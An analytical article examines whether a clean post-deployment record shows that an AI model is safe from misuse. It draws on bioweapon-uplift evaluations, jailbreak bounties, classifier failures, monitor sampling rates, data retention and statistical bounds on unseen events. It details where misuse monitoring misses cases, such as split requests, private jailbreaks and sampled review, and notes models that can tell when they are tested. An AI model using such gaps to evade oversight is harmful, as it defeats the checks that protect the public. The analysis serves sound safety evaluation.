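# Absence of observed misuse after deployment as evidence that an AI model is safe

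## What the argument claims, premise by premise

If nobody has reported serious misuse of an AI model in the months since its release, its developer, or someone defending the developer, may infer that the model is safe. People reason the same way about drugs and aircraft, counting years of uneventful use in a product's favour. For language models, the argument goes back at least to 2019.

A person or group misuses an AI model when they use it to cause or prepare harm. A fraudster who has a chatbot write phishing emails misuses it, and so does someone who asks it how to grow a pathogen they plan to release. Harm that a model causes without any user wanting it does not count as misuse. Much of the dispute is about catastrophic misuse, which could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The standard example is help with a biological weapon.

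Developers use safeguards to stop or limit misuse of a capable model. They train models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, automated filters that flag or block prompts or answers that appear dangerous. They also ban accounts and restrict some versions to vetted customers. People who want the blocked answers write jailbreaks, prompts that get around these safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions across a whole field.

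### The inability argument and saturation

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes two ways a developer can show that its model is safe. The developer can show that the model has no dangerous capabilities, which is the inability argument, or that the model is safe even if it has them. If the inability argument holds, safeguards matter little, because someone who stole or jailbroke the model would gain nothing dangerous.

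*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the argument's standard structure. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, first lists ways unrestricted users could cause a catastrophe with the model. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The developer trains the model on the tasks and finds that it still fails. The argument also requires that such training reliably brings out an ability the model has, that the model will not acquire the ability later during deployment, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking up strategies. Clymer and colleagues expected trouble with the last requirement, since users can combine a model with other software in ways no red team will have thought of.

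All this depends on tasks that the model fails, and developers are running out of them. A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer show that they lack a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a set of virology questions on which human experts scored 22.1%. Every Claude model in the comparison beat the experts, so Anthropic now reports the score only to track the trend. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, Astra is above the warning threshold on three of the four biology tests for the "High" danger level. OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated and is considering dropping them. It has already dropped two hacking tests for that reason. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, describes an earlier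 OpenAI model in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) as highly capable on all the biology benchmarks SecureBio had run.

A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. Anthropic ran a trial to measure uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with a model than without it. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' scale, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, and every participant made errors that would have caused the plan to fail. Anthropic still applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to the model, which it described as a precaution. OpenAI also acted without proof in July 2025, when it activated its safeguards for High biological capability on ChatGPT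 Agent while saying that it had no definitive evidence of the danger. By that August, Stein-Perlman counted four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) that had gone from denying dangerous biological capabilities to saying that their best models might have them. He had thought the earlier denials were poorly supported. Clymer and colleagues had forecast roughly this shift, with developers relying first on their models' inability to cause harm and later on the measures around the models.

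Anthropic still relies on the inability argument for its weaker models, which it says would contribute little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. OpenAI still uses it to argue that Astra is below the higher "Critical" level in biology, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for that level.

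For models in between, tests can neither rule the danger out nor establish it. Anthropic gives three reasons why establishing it is difficult: it does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory knowledge matters, and testers have to use stand-ins for the truly dangerous tasks. Developers in this position look for other evidence, which can be weak. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that Anthropic had based a judgement about automated research primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff when most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated. That judgement did not concern misuse, but developers assessing misuse face the same problem of inconclusive tests. A year of public use looks like solid evidence compared with such a survey, because real attackers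 could have been among the users.

### The six premises

A clean record is a stated period, T, in which nobody has observed a stated kind of misuse, K. The argument from a clean record to safety runs as follows.

1. Nobody has observed misuse of kind K in period T.
2. Had such misuse occurred, someone would probably have observed it by now.
3. So it probably did not occur.
4. Had the model been able to enable K, someone would have tried and succeeded in T.
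5. So the model is safe in respect of K.
6. Conditions will stay as they were.

Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2, and premise 5 follows from premises 3 and 4, so a critic has to find fault with premise 1, 2, 4 or 6.

Premise 1 depends on who looked for misuse and how narrowly they defined K. For example, the records may show no attack with a biological weapon but still show requests for help with one.

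Premise 2 requires that somebody, such as the provider, the police or a journalist, was in a position to notice misuse, and that enough time has passed for them to notice and report it. The word "probably" also matters, because the less likely these observers would have been to stay silent if misuse had happened, the more their silence counts as evidence against it.

Premise 4 contains two claims, that someone tried to commit K and that the attempt would have worked with a capable model. If hardly anyone wants to commit K, even a very dangerous model can go years without an incident. And a person who gets good instructions from a model may still fail because they lack the money or the laboratory to carry them out.

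People tend to leave premise 6 unstated. But a developer who cites the record usually wants to take a further step, such as keeping the model on sale or releasing a stronger one, and the record covers only past users, safeguards and model versions.

### Three conclusions from one record

"Safe" in premise 5 is imprecise, and people draw at least three different conclusions from the absence of observed misuse. The most modest is that misuse of the model has so far done little harm. This conclusion needs only premises 1 to 3, plus premise 6 if someone treats it as a forecast.

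A developer may conclude instead that its safeguards work. In September 2026, the broadcaster KEYT reported a similar claim by Anthropic, which said there was evidence that its safeguards were working but that stronger ones would be necessary. Drawing this conclusion from an absence of observed misuse requires assuming that people tried to misuse the model and that the safeguards stopped them.

The third conclusion is that the model lacks the capability. This is the inability argument, based on real-world use instead of tests. It requires that people tried to misuse the model, got past the safeguards or never encountered them, and still failed. This conclusion is in tension with the second. An attempt blocked by a classifier is not evidence of whether the model could have helped, and if the model could not have helped, the record would have been just as clean with the classifier switched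 off.

Something close to that happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and produced about 133 million exchanges. According to a news story on Webull, Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged concern that similar gaps could exist elsewhere.

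Taken at face value, this is a clean record with a great deal of exposure, meaning use in which misuse could have occurred. It somewhat supports the conclusion that those conversations did little harm, depending on how thoroughly Anthropic searched them. It doesn't support the conclusion that the classifiers work, because they were off. Whether it supports the third conclusion depends on how many of the 50,000 paid contractors wanted a biological weapon and asked for help with one. That number is probably close to zero, in which case the 133 million exchanges provide almost no evidence about what the model could have done for someone seeking such a weapon.

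### OpenAI's statement on GPT-2

OpenAI made an early version of the argument when it released its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Worried about misuse, it published the smallest version first and larger ones over the following months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) calls this staged release and explains that the intervals left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. By August 2019, a version with 774 million parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) was public, and OpenAI in effect made the absence of observed misuse one condition for releasing the full version. It said that it planned to do so in a few months, but that malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan.

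OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November and listed five findings. The fourth was that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. The third finding was that detecting the model's output is hard. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of texts from the full model. The company considered this too low to rely on without other information and human judgement, and it expected detection to get harder as models grew.

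So OpenAI asserted premise 1 and, in the preceding finding, gave a reason to doubt premise 2. It also had limited ability to detect misuse, because anyone could download the smaller versions and run them on their own machine, and OpenAI could see mostly what people chose to discuss publicly.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained GPT-2 further on four extremist ideologies and shown that it could then generate propaganda for them, so the clean record could not prove that the model lacked the capability. The record also came mainly from smaller models than the one OpenAI was about to publish, so the argument needed premise 6 to cover the full model. OpenAI had some evidence for that premise. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's texts a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter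 version, and OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. But OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable and coherent, which is a reason not to apply the 2019 record to later systems.

OpenAI presented the absence of observed misuse as one consideration among several, not as proof that GPT-2 was safe, and stated most of the objections alongside it.

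### Statements of the same form in 2026

A large developer can hardly claim in 2026 that nobody misuses its models, because developers publish the cases they find. Anthropic's September *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations in seven areas, from scams to biological misuse, but none of this misuse involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. Claims that no misuse has been observed therefore tend to be narrower, and cover a particular kind of harm, a particular model, or a particular tool that attackers would need.

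Anthropic's February *Risk Report* argues from the apparent absence of a tool for misuse, the universal jailbreak. Anthropic expects that a non-expert building a biological weapon would need a model's help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak that keeps working. Since May 2025, when it launched upgraded classifiers and a programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, Anthropic has "not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreaks". "Publicly known" here means that an ordinary internet search would find them. The firms Anthropic hires to search private online spaces had found none either. Anthropic concludes that effective public jailbreaks of these classifiers are rare.

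Premise 2 is well supported for public jailbreaks, since Anthropic can find anything an ordinary search can find. Premise 4 also has unusual support, because more than 100 hackers a month have tried to jailbreak the model for rewards of up to $45,000. But some of them, along with other outside testers, found jailbreaks that never became public, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. Most of these jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse. The record is therefore clean only for public jailbreaks. Anthropic's searchers found no jailbreaks that criminals were keeping to themselves, but Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say whether none existed or the searchers failed to get into the places where they would be.

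OpenAI's nearest equivalent concerns the model's own conduct, not misuse. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added to its explanation of the limits of its tests for whether the model stays within the bounds people set for it. In a note on the change, OpenAI warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It asks readers to weigh that absence together with the failures that remain, the signs that the model can tell when it is being tested, and the limits of the company's monitoring. The monitoring limits raise premise 2 again, in a setting where OpenAI designed the tests and could read the transcripts.

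## When the absence of reports is evidence

Absence of evidence is evidence of absence when the evidence would probably have appeared if there were something to find. A quiet smoke alarm is good evidence that nothing in the house is burning if the alarm works, but not if someone has taken out the battery. People who distrust clean records often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is true of the alarm without a battery but false as a general rule.

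Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality quoted on the economics site Econlib, gives a short proof that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't hold in general. Applied to AI, the proof starts with an observer who doesn't yet know whether a report of misuse will appear. The probability they now assign to the model being dangerous is a weighted average of the probability they would assign after a report and the probability they would assign after no report. If a report would raise that probability, the absence of one must lower it.

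Absence of evidence may lower the probability of a hypothesis only a little. Yudkowsky's example of a bad inference is the appeal to gaps in the fossil record, because fossils form so rarely that a missing one means little. The philosopher Elliott Sober also used fossils as the central example in a 2009 paper on the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". If two species share an ancestor, creatures intermediate between them once lived. Suppose a dig had a 2% chance of finding a fossil of one if the species share an ancestor, and no chance if they don't. Finding none is then 98% probable if they share an ancestor and certain if they don't. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.98, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. Someone who thought common ancestry 50% likely before the dig should think it 49.5% likely afterwards.

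Altman and Bland's complaint in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995) is narrower than the title, and Yudkowsky's proof does not refute it. They objected to doctors calling a clinical trial "negative" when it was too small to detect a real difference. One trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. With so few patients, it had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if the difference the investigators cared about was real. A test at the conventional threshold also gives a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference. The null result was therefore about 95% probable either way, so the likelihood ratio was about 1 and nobody should have changed their mind. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their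 data allowed for a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

Counting such results can also mislead. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant benefit, so a simple count would have suggested that the drugs didn't work, but the pooled data showed that they reduced mortality by 22%. Similarly, reports of no misuse from ten AI companies are little better evidence than a report from one if none of the companies was in a position to see misuse.

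When someone claims there is "no evidence" of a danger, Altman and Bland would first ask whether there is any information at all. If there is, they would want an estimate of the effect's size and the uncertainty around it. A rough estimate for misuse of an AI model requires three numbers.

### From silence to a probability

Let *a* be the number of misuse events of kind K that one would expect in the period if the model were dangerous. It covers both halves of premise 4, since an event happens only if someone tries and succeeds. Let *d* be the chance that anybody ever detects and records a given event, and *v* the share of those recorded events that are visible by now. The expected number of visible reports from a dangerous model is then

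m = a × d × v.

To find the chance of seeing no reports from the expected number of visible reports, m, we can divide the period into a large number of short slices, n. Each slice has a chance of about m/n of producing a visible report, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − m/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−m), or e (about 2.718) to the power −m. If a safe model yields no reports, the chance of seeing none is 1 when the model is safe, so exp(−m) is also the likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe.

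A developer's truthful announcement that it has seen no misuse can be weak or strong evidence of safety, depending on how much misuse a dangerous model would cause. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, *d* is 0.2, and every recorded event is already visible, so *v* is 1. If a dangerous model would lead to two misuse events in the period, *m* is 0.4 and the chance of seeing no misuse from such a model is 67%. Seeing none lowers the observer's probability of danger from 50% to about 40%. If a dangerous model would lead to 100 events, *m* is 20, and seeing none lowers the probability to about two in a billion.

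| Expected visible reports if dangerous (m) | Chance of silence if dangerous | Probability of danger after silence, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 48% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 40% | 86% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 77% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 31% |
| 20 | 2 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 2 in 100 million |

Because *m* is the product of the three numbers, a very small value for any of them makes *m* small unless the others are large enough to compensate. A month after release, *v* may be close to zero for crimes that take a year to come to light. The value of *m* also can't exceed *a*. If even a dangerous model would lead to only 0.1 catastrophes in the period, perfect and instant detection would lower the observer's probability that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 48%.

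The formula can also support the developer's claim. For Anthropic's claim about public universal jailbreaks, *d* is close to 1, and the rewards drew enough attempts that *a* should be high if the classifiers are weak. But for jailbreaks that criminals keep secret, *d* could have almost any value.

Nobody knows these numbers exactly, and using averages makes silence look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose that *d* is still 0.2 and the observer thinks a dangerous model would lead to either two events or 100, with equal probability. The average is 51 events, which would make *m* about 10 and silence almost impossible. The observer should instead average the chances of silence, which are 67% with two events and practically zero with 100. The result is about 34%, so the probability of danger falls only to 25%. Most of that 25% comes from the possibility that the model is dangerous but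 few people would have misused it.

### The rule of three

Doctors have a shortcut for the same problem. The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). By their account, some surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications during the boom in keyhole surgery.

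Suppose that each of *n* independent trials has the same chance *p* of going wrong. The chance that none does is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so *p* is about 3/n. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which Eypasch and colleagues give for *n* above 30. It matches the m = 3 row in the table because a risk of 3/n would produce three events on average, with a 5% chance of seeing none.

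In Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example, doctors had given a new agent to 167 patients without a serious reaction, while the older agent caused about 15 reactions per 10,000 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or about 180 per 10,000, which is twelve times the old rate. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction. If it were ten times as risky, the chance would be about 8%. The record is therefore some evidence that the new agent isn't far more dangerous than the old one, but almost no evidence that it is safer.

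*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moved low-risk heart patients to beds without heart monitors. After 100 patients and no cardiac arrests, the hospital can infer that the risk is low, but not that it is zero. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 3%.

A cardiac arrest on a ward is hard to miss, whereas misuse of a chatbot is easy to miss. If a detection system has a recall of *d*, meaning that it catches that share of real misuse, each trial produces a visible event with a chance of only p × d. The rule of three then puts the bound on p × d, so the bound on *p* itself is

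3 / (n × d).

With *d* at 0.2, the bound is five times as high. Multiplying it by *n* gives the expected number of events at that rate, which is 3/d, or 15, regardless of *n*. A developer with a million users and one with a billion can therefore each have a clean record while 15 cases of misuse have gone unseen. That number would be trivial at that scale if the cases were phishing campaigns, but not if they were people getting real help towards a biological weapon.

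The bound also depends on what counts as a trial, and only serious attempts to get help with a weapon should count. If each of the 133 million unfiltered contractor exchanges at Anthropic were a trial, the bound would be about two per 100 million, before allowing for recall. With ten serious attempts, all observed and none successful, the exact upper bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds is 26%. With two attempts it is 78%, and with none there is no bound.

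Some statisticians object to reporting only an upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2002 article in *The American Statistician*, argues that people should include what they already know in the calculation, as a prior. Common priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. For the 167 patients, a flat prior gives an expected risk of 59 per 10,000, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 30. The article also warns that a deliberately pessimistic bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For AI misuse, this means that a developer should state its estimates of *a* and *d* and where they came from. Using 3/n instead assumes that *d* is 1 without saying so.

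### Attackers who learn

The calculations so far assume that events are independent, so that each has the same chance of detection whatever happened to the others. This is a fair assumption for drug reactions, which don't adapt to avoid detection, but attackers learn from earlier attempts. Someone who finds a wording that a classifier misses will use it again and may sell it, and someone who loses an account can come back with a different method. Undetected misuse will therefore tend to cluster around the few methods that work.

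In the earlier case of 100 expected events and a *d* of 0.2, silence would be much weaker evidence if everyone used the same method. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the provider's monitoring recognises that method. Each event still has a 20% chance of detection, but the provider sees either all the events or none of them, so the chance of silence is about 80%, and the observer who started at 50% ends at 44%. If the attackers instead used five methods, each with an independent 20% chance of being recognised, the chance of silence would be 0.8^5, or 33%, and the observer would end at 25%. The strength of the evidence in these cases depends on the number of different methods, and silence after 100 attacks with one method is only slightly more informative than silence after a single attack.

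In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1991) found an equally large effect in aircraft software. Some designers had proposed having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong together. Butler and Finelli calculated the probability of failure in an hour of flight if each version runs once a second and fails one run in a million. If the versions fail independently, the probability is about 1 in 100 million. If they don't, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. The designers couldn't establish independence by experiment, because they would have had to measure joint failures as rare as the system failures they were trying to rule out.

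AI developers who stack several safeguards face a similar problem if one jailbreak can get past all of them. Their problem is worse in one respect, because attackers look for weaknesses on purpose, while programmers who make the same mistake do so by accident.

Because attackers learn, their chance of success also changes over time. The rule of three bounds their average chance of success in the past. If attackers are better at using models now than they were last year, a bound based on last year's clean record is too low for this year.

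### How much failure-free running can prove

Two papers from 1993 are about how long software must run without failing before anyone can call it extremely reliable. A common target for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict target is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

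Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer has no prior view of what it is. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running a thousand more without one. For even odds of a billion more hours, an observer must already have watched a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

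An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach high confidence sooner, but that confidence comes mostly from the beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a developer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand. The developer essentially has to believe in the million-hour median before testing begins.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result by a more traditional method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it first failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

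Fixing faults along the way doesn't make the method work. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a small program one at a time. The early bugs showed up quickly, but each later one was rarer than the one before. To reach the target, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, so the observer needs a new period of failure-free running after each fix. An AI developer who replaces the model or retrains a classifier every few months likewise needs a new period after each change.

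Developers learn quickly about ordinary faults, such as wrong answers to common questions, because so many people use their models. With 100 million people using a chatbot at once, instead of 10,000 copies running, the million years of waiting shrinks to about 100 hours. This doesn't hold for misuse, because only the time people spend trying to misuse the model counts. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software is reliable only relative to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert reliability in one environment into reliability in another. We therefore can't treat a billion hours of homework help as equivalent to any known number of hours of attack.

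For catastrophic misuse, then, the record has to be measured in calendar time, and it is still very short. Suppose that a model has gone a year without contributing to a catastrophe and that everyone would have noticed if it had. An observer with no other information can justify a 50% chance of a second such year and a 1 in 11 chance of ten more. Most observers will rightly be more optimistic because they have other information, such as how rarely people tried to cause catastrophes before chatbots existed. But their optimism then comes from that information and hardly at all from the year without one.

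Developers may also point to their earlier models, none of which led to a disaster. Littlewood and Strigini consider the same argument about a development method that has always worked. With no prior knowledge, the expected chance of success after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five harmless models this is 6/7, which leaves a one in seven chance that the sixth is harmful. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. A developer can't rely heavily on that assumption if it advertises its new model as far more capable than the last.

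Very reliable systems are still possible. The Bell telephone company's switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that an engineer who had built such a system wouldn't know it was that reliable until after a great deal of use. In their analysis, combining a long run without failures with evidence about how the system was built helps, but not dramatically.

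### One incident against many quiet months

A single confirmed incident usually changes the estimated rate of misuse far more than a quiet month does. Suppose an observer uses Littlewood and Strigini's method, with prior beliefs that carry as much weight as seeing one failure in 100 months. A quiet month would lower the expected rate from 1/100 to 1/101, a fall of about 1%, while a month with one incident would nearly double it, to 2/101. It would then take 99 quiet months to bring the estimate back to 1/100.

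The same asymmetry appears when the only question is whether the model is dangerous. In the earlier case, a dangerous model would produce 0.4 visible reports in the period and a safe model would produce none. But reporters and investigators make mistakes, so we can assume that either kind of model also attracts 0.01 false reports on average. An absence of reports still lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 40%, because false reports are equally likely to be missing in both cases. If at least one report arrives, the probability rises to 97%. This fits Yudkowsky's weighted average. An absence of reports was the more likely outcome, so it changes the estimate only a little, and the less likely outcome has to change it much more for the two to balance.

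The size of the jump depends on the average number of false reports. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.01, a report raises the observer's probability only to 71%. The effect is extreme for very rare events. *The First Positive*, an article on medical testing, considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it gives a false alarm for one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of those who test positive have it, because there are about 19 false positives for each real case. Missed cases have little effect by comparison. If the test also misses a tenth of the real cases, the figure drops only to 4.5%.

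Catastrophic misuse is rare, so the first alarming report of it is quite likely to be wrong. Before it can outweigh a long period without reports, investigators need to confirm that someone caused or prepared harm and used this model to do it. To count against the claim that the model lacks the capability, the incident must also involve some uplift, meaning help beyond what the user could have got from other sources. A transcript in which a model recites a textbook to a would-be poisoner shows very little about the model, even though it shows that the user had bad intentions.

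For common kinds of misuse, an absence of reports can be stronger evidence than another report. If a provider normally finds five phishing operations a month, finding a sixth is weak evidence that anything has changed. If nothing had changed, the probability of finding none in a month would be exp(−5), or less than 1%. After such a month, the provider should check whether its monitoring has stopped working before it concludes that the phishing has stopped.

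## What a provider can see on its own service

A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt before the model answers it, so nobody is better placed to notice misuse. To record a case, the company still has to keep the traffic long enough to examine it, flag the right part, have someone read what it flagged, connect that with the user's other activity, and decide that it amounts to misuse. The company misses some cases at every step.

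The provider's recall is the product of the success rates at these steps, each measured on the cases that got through the one before. Suppose that 90% of misuse is in traffic the provider can search, classifiers flag 70% of that, a second filter keeps 60% of what they flag, and reviewers recognise 80% of the cases that reach them. Recall is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 30%, even though each step succeeds more often than it fails. Other routes can add to this total, which would rise to 37% if tip-offs independently revealed one case in ten. These percentages are invented, because developers mostly don't publish the recall of their own systems.

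### Which traffic the provider keeps

Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers. The provider can still run a classifier on each exchange as it happens, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* refers to separate rules for flagged content, which apply regardless of the contract. But the provider keeps no record of the traffic that no classifier flagged, including all the misuse that the classifiers missed, so it can't search that traffic later when it has a better classifier or learns of a new jailbreak.

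Anthropic decided that this was too little for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept prompts to Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). The rule applied on every platform that offers the models, so customers could not avoid it by using a cloud company such as Microsoft. Anthropic let eligible customers keep zero data retention on its earlier models, so it still sees less of how they use those. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on the new terms.

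Anthropic has since made an exception for eligible customers, promising them zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until a new monitoring system is ready later in the autumn (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). A clean record for Fable 5 therefore covers a period when Anthropic kept everything for a month and a period when it keeps much less from some large customers. Employees of banks and insurers are unlikely to be planning a biological attack, but thieves do steal their login details.

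Thirty days is also short compared with the weeks or months that Anthropic expects a non-expert's weapon project to take. If a project took six months, a reviewer would find at most about a sixth of it in the stored traffic at any one time. If a filter failed in May and nobody noticed until the following April, most of the traffic it should have caught would have been deleted.

### What the classifiers flag

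Anthropic's (2026) Responsible Scaling Policy page still includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 for handling misuse in four layers. The first layer is access control, which decides who gets which safeguards. The second uses real-time classifiers to score the prompt, and then the answer as the model writes it. The third is slower monitoring, in which a model that needs little compute scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. In the fourth, staff respond to newly discovered jailbreaks, retrain the classifiers and decide difficult cases. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists safeguards with much the same parts.

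Misuse can first go undetected at the access controls, because Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers after vetting them by hand. For these users, the vetting has to replace the classifiers. The classifiers also cover only certain kinds of content, and some requests within those kinds could serve either medicine or a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5 passes such requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. This limits what the user can get from Fable 5, but it doesn't establish that anyone meant harm, and most people who trigger it are probably doing ordinary biology. Some of the biological work that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 had passed its classifiers by design.

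The slower monitoring may cover only a sample. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's second such report, gives the sampling rates for traffic inside Anthropic. This monitoring looks mainly for bad behaviour by the models, not misuse by customers, but it gives an idea of how much a developer can examine. One monitor covers a quarter of the potentially consequential actions that common coding agents take, 0.2% of other traffic in which a model operates software tools, and roughly 0.02% of the rest. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in the type of traffic sampled at 0.2%.

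Sampling is more likely to include a heavy user than these rates suggest. If each exchange has an independent 0.2% chance of selection, the monitor has an 18% chance of reading at least one exchange from a user with 100, and an 86% chance for a user with 1,000. But the monitor probably can't recognise misuse from one exchange if the user has divided the project into innocent-looking questions.

### What people review

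People can read only a tiny part of what the classifiers flag. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, a second automated stage chooses about 50 cases a week for researchers to read.

Providers need such a stage because real misuse is rare. Suppose that a service handles a million conversations a week, of which ten are misuse, and that the first classifier flags all ten along with 0.1% of the others. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, and reviewers who read 50 flags a week would need about 20 weeks to get through them. A second filter that cuts the false alarms by a factor of 185 but also discards six of the ten real cases would leave the reviewers with four real cases and five or six false ones. The system would look accurate to them because nearly half of what they read is real misuse, and they could not tell that six cases were missing.

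The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites the August report's finding that the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of roughly 185. In two of the cases Anthropic measured, the stage also discarded most of the true alarms. thezvi thinks this is tolerable if the losses are random, because a persistent problem would still show up eventually. If the losses follow a pattern, the same kind of bad behaviour could go undetected every time. Patterned losses are more worrying for misuse, since attackers repeat whatever works.

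Newer systems also change who reads customer traffic. Under the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that Anthropic is building, customers can keep stored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends its flags directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August. The system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal but not the prompts or answers behind it.

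Both designs make it possible to monitor customers who would otherwise allow no storage, which should raise the share of misuse that is detected. They also leave the developer knowing less about each case. A bank that receives a flag about a stolen password has good reason to investigate, but it may fix the problem without telling the developer. If the customer itself is misusing the model, a flag that goes only to the customer is of little use. A statement by Anthropic that it had seen no misuse among these customers would depend partly on what they chose to report.

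### How accounts are linked and cases opened

Many harmful projects consist of requests that are unremarkable on their own. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios and other reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A computer security student might ask either question, but asking both about the same company could be preparation for a break-in.

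To see the pattern, the provider has to know that the same person is behind both conversations. This is easy within one account if the provider has kept the traffic. It is harder when someone spreads the work over several accounts, and harder still when the account belongs to somebody else. Anthropic reports that attackers have used a compromised account or key against the customer it belonged to. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Anthropic had an interest in arguing that this is necessary, since it was defending an unpopular retention rule, but OpenAI agrees that it needs some context over time to detect such risks. The two companies disagreed mainly about who should hold the data.

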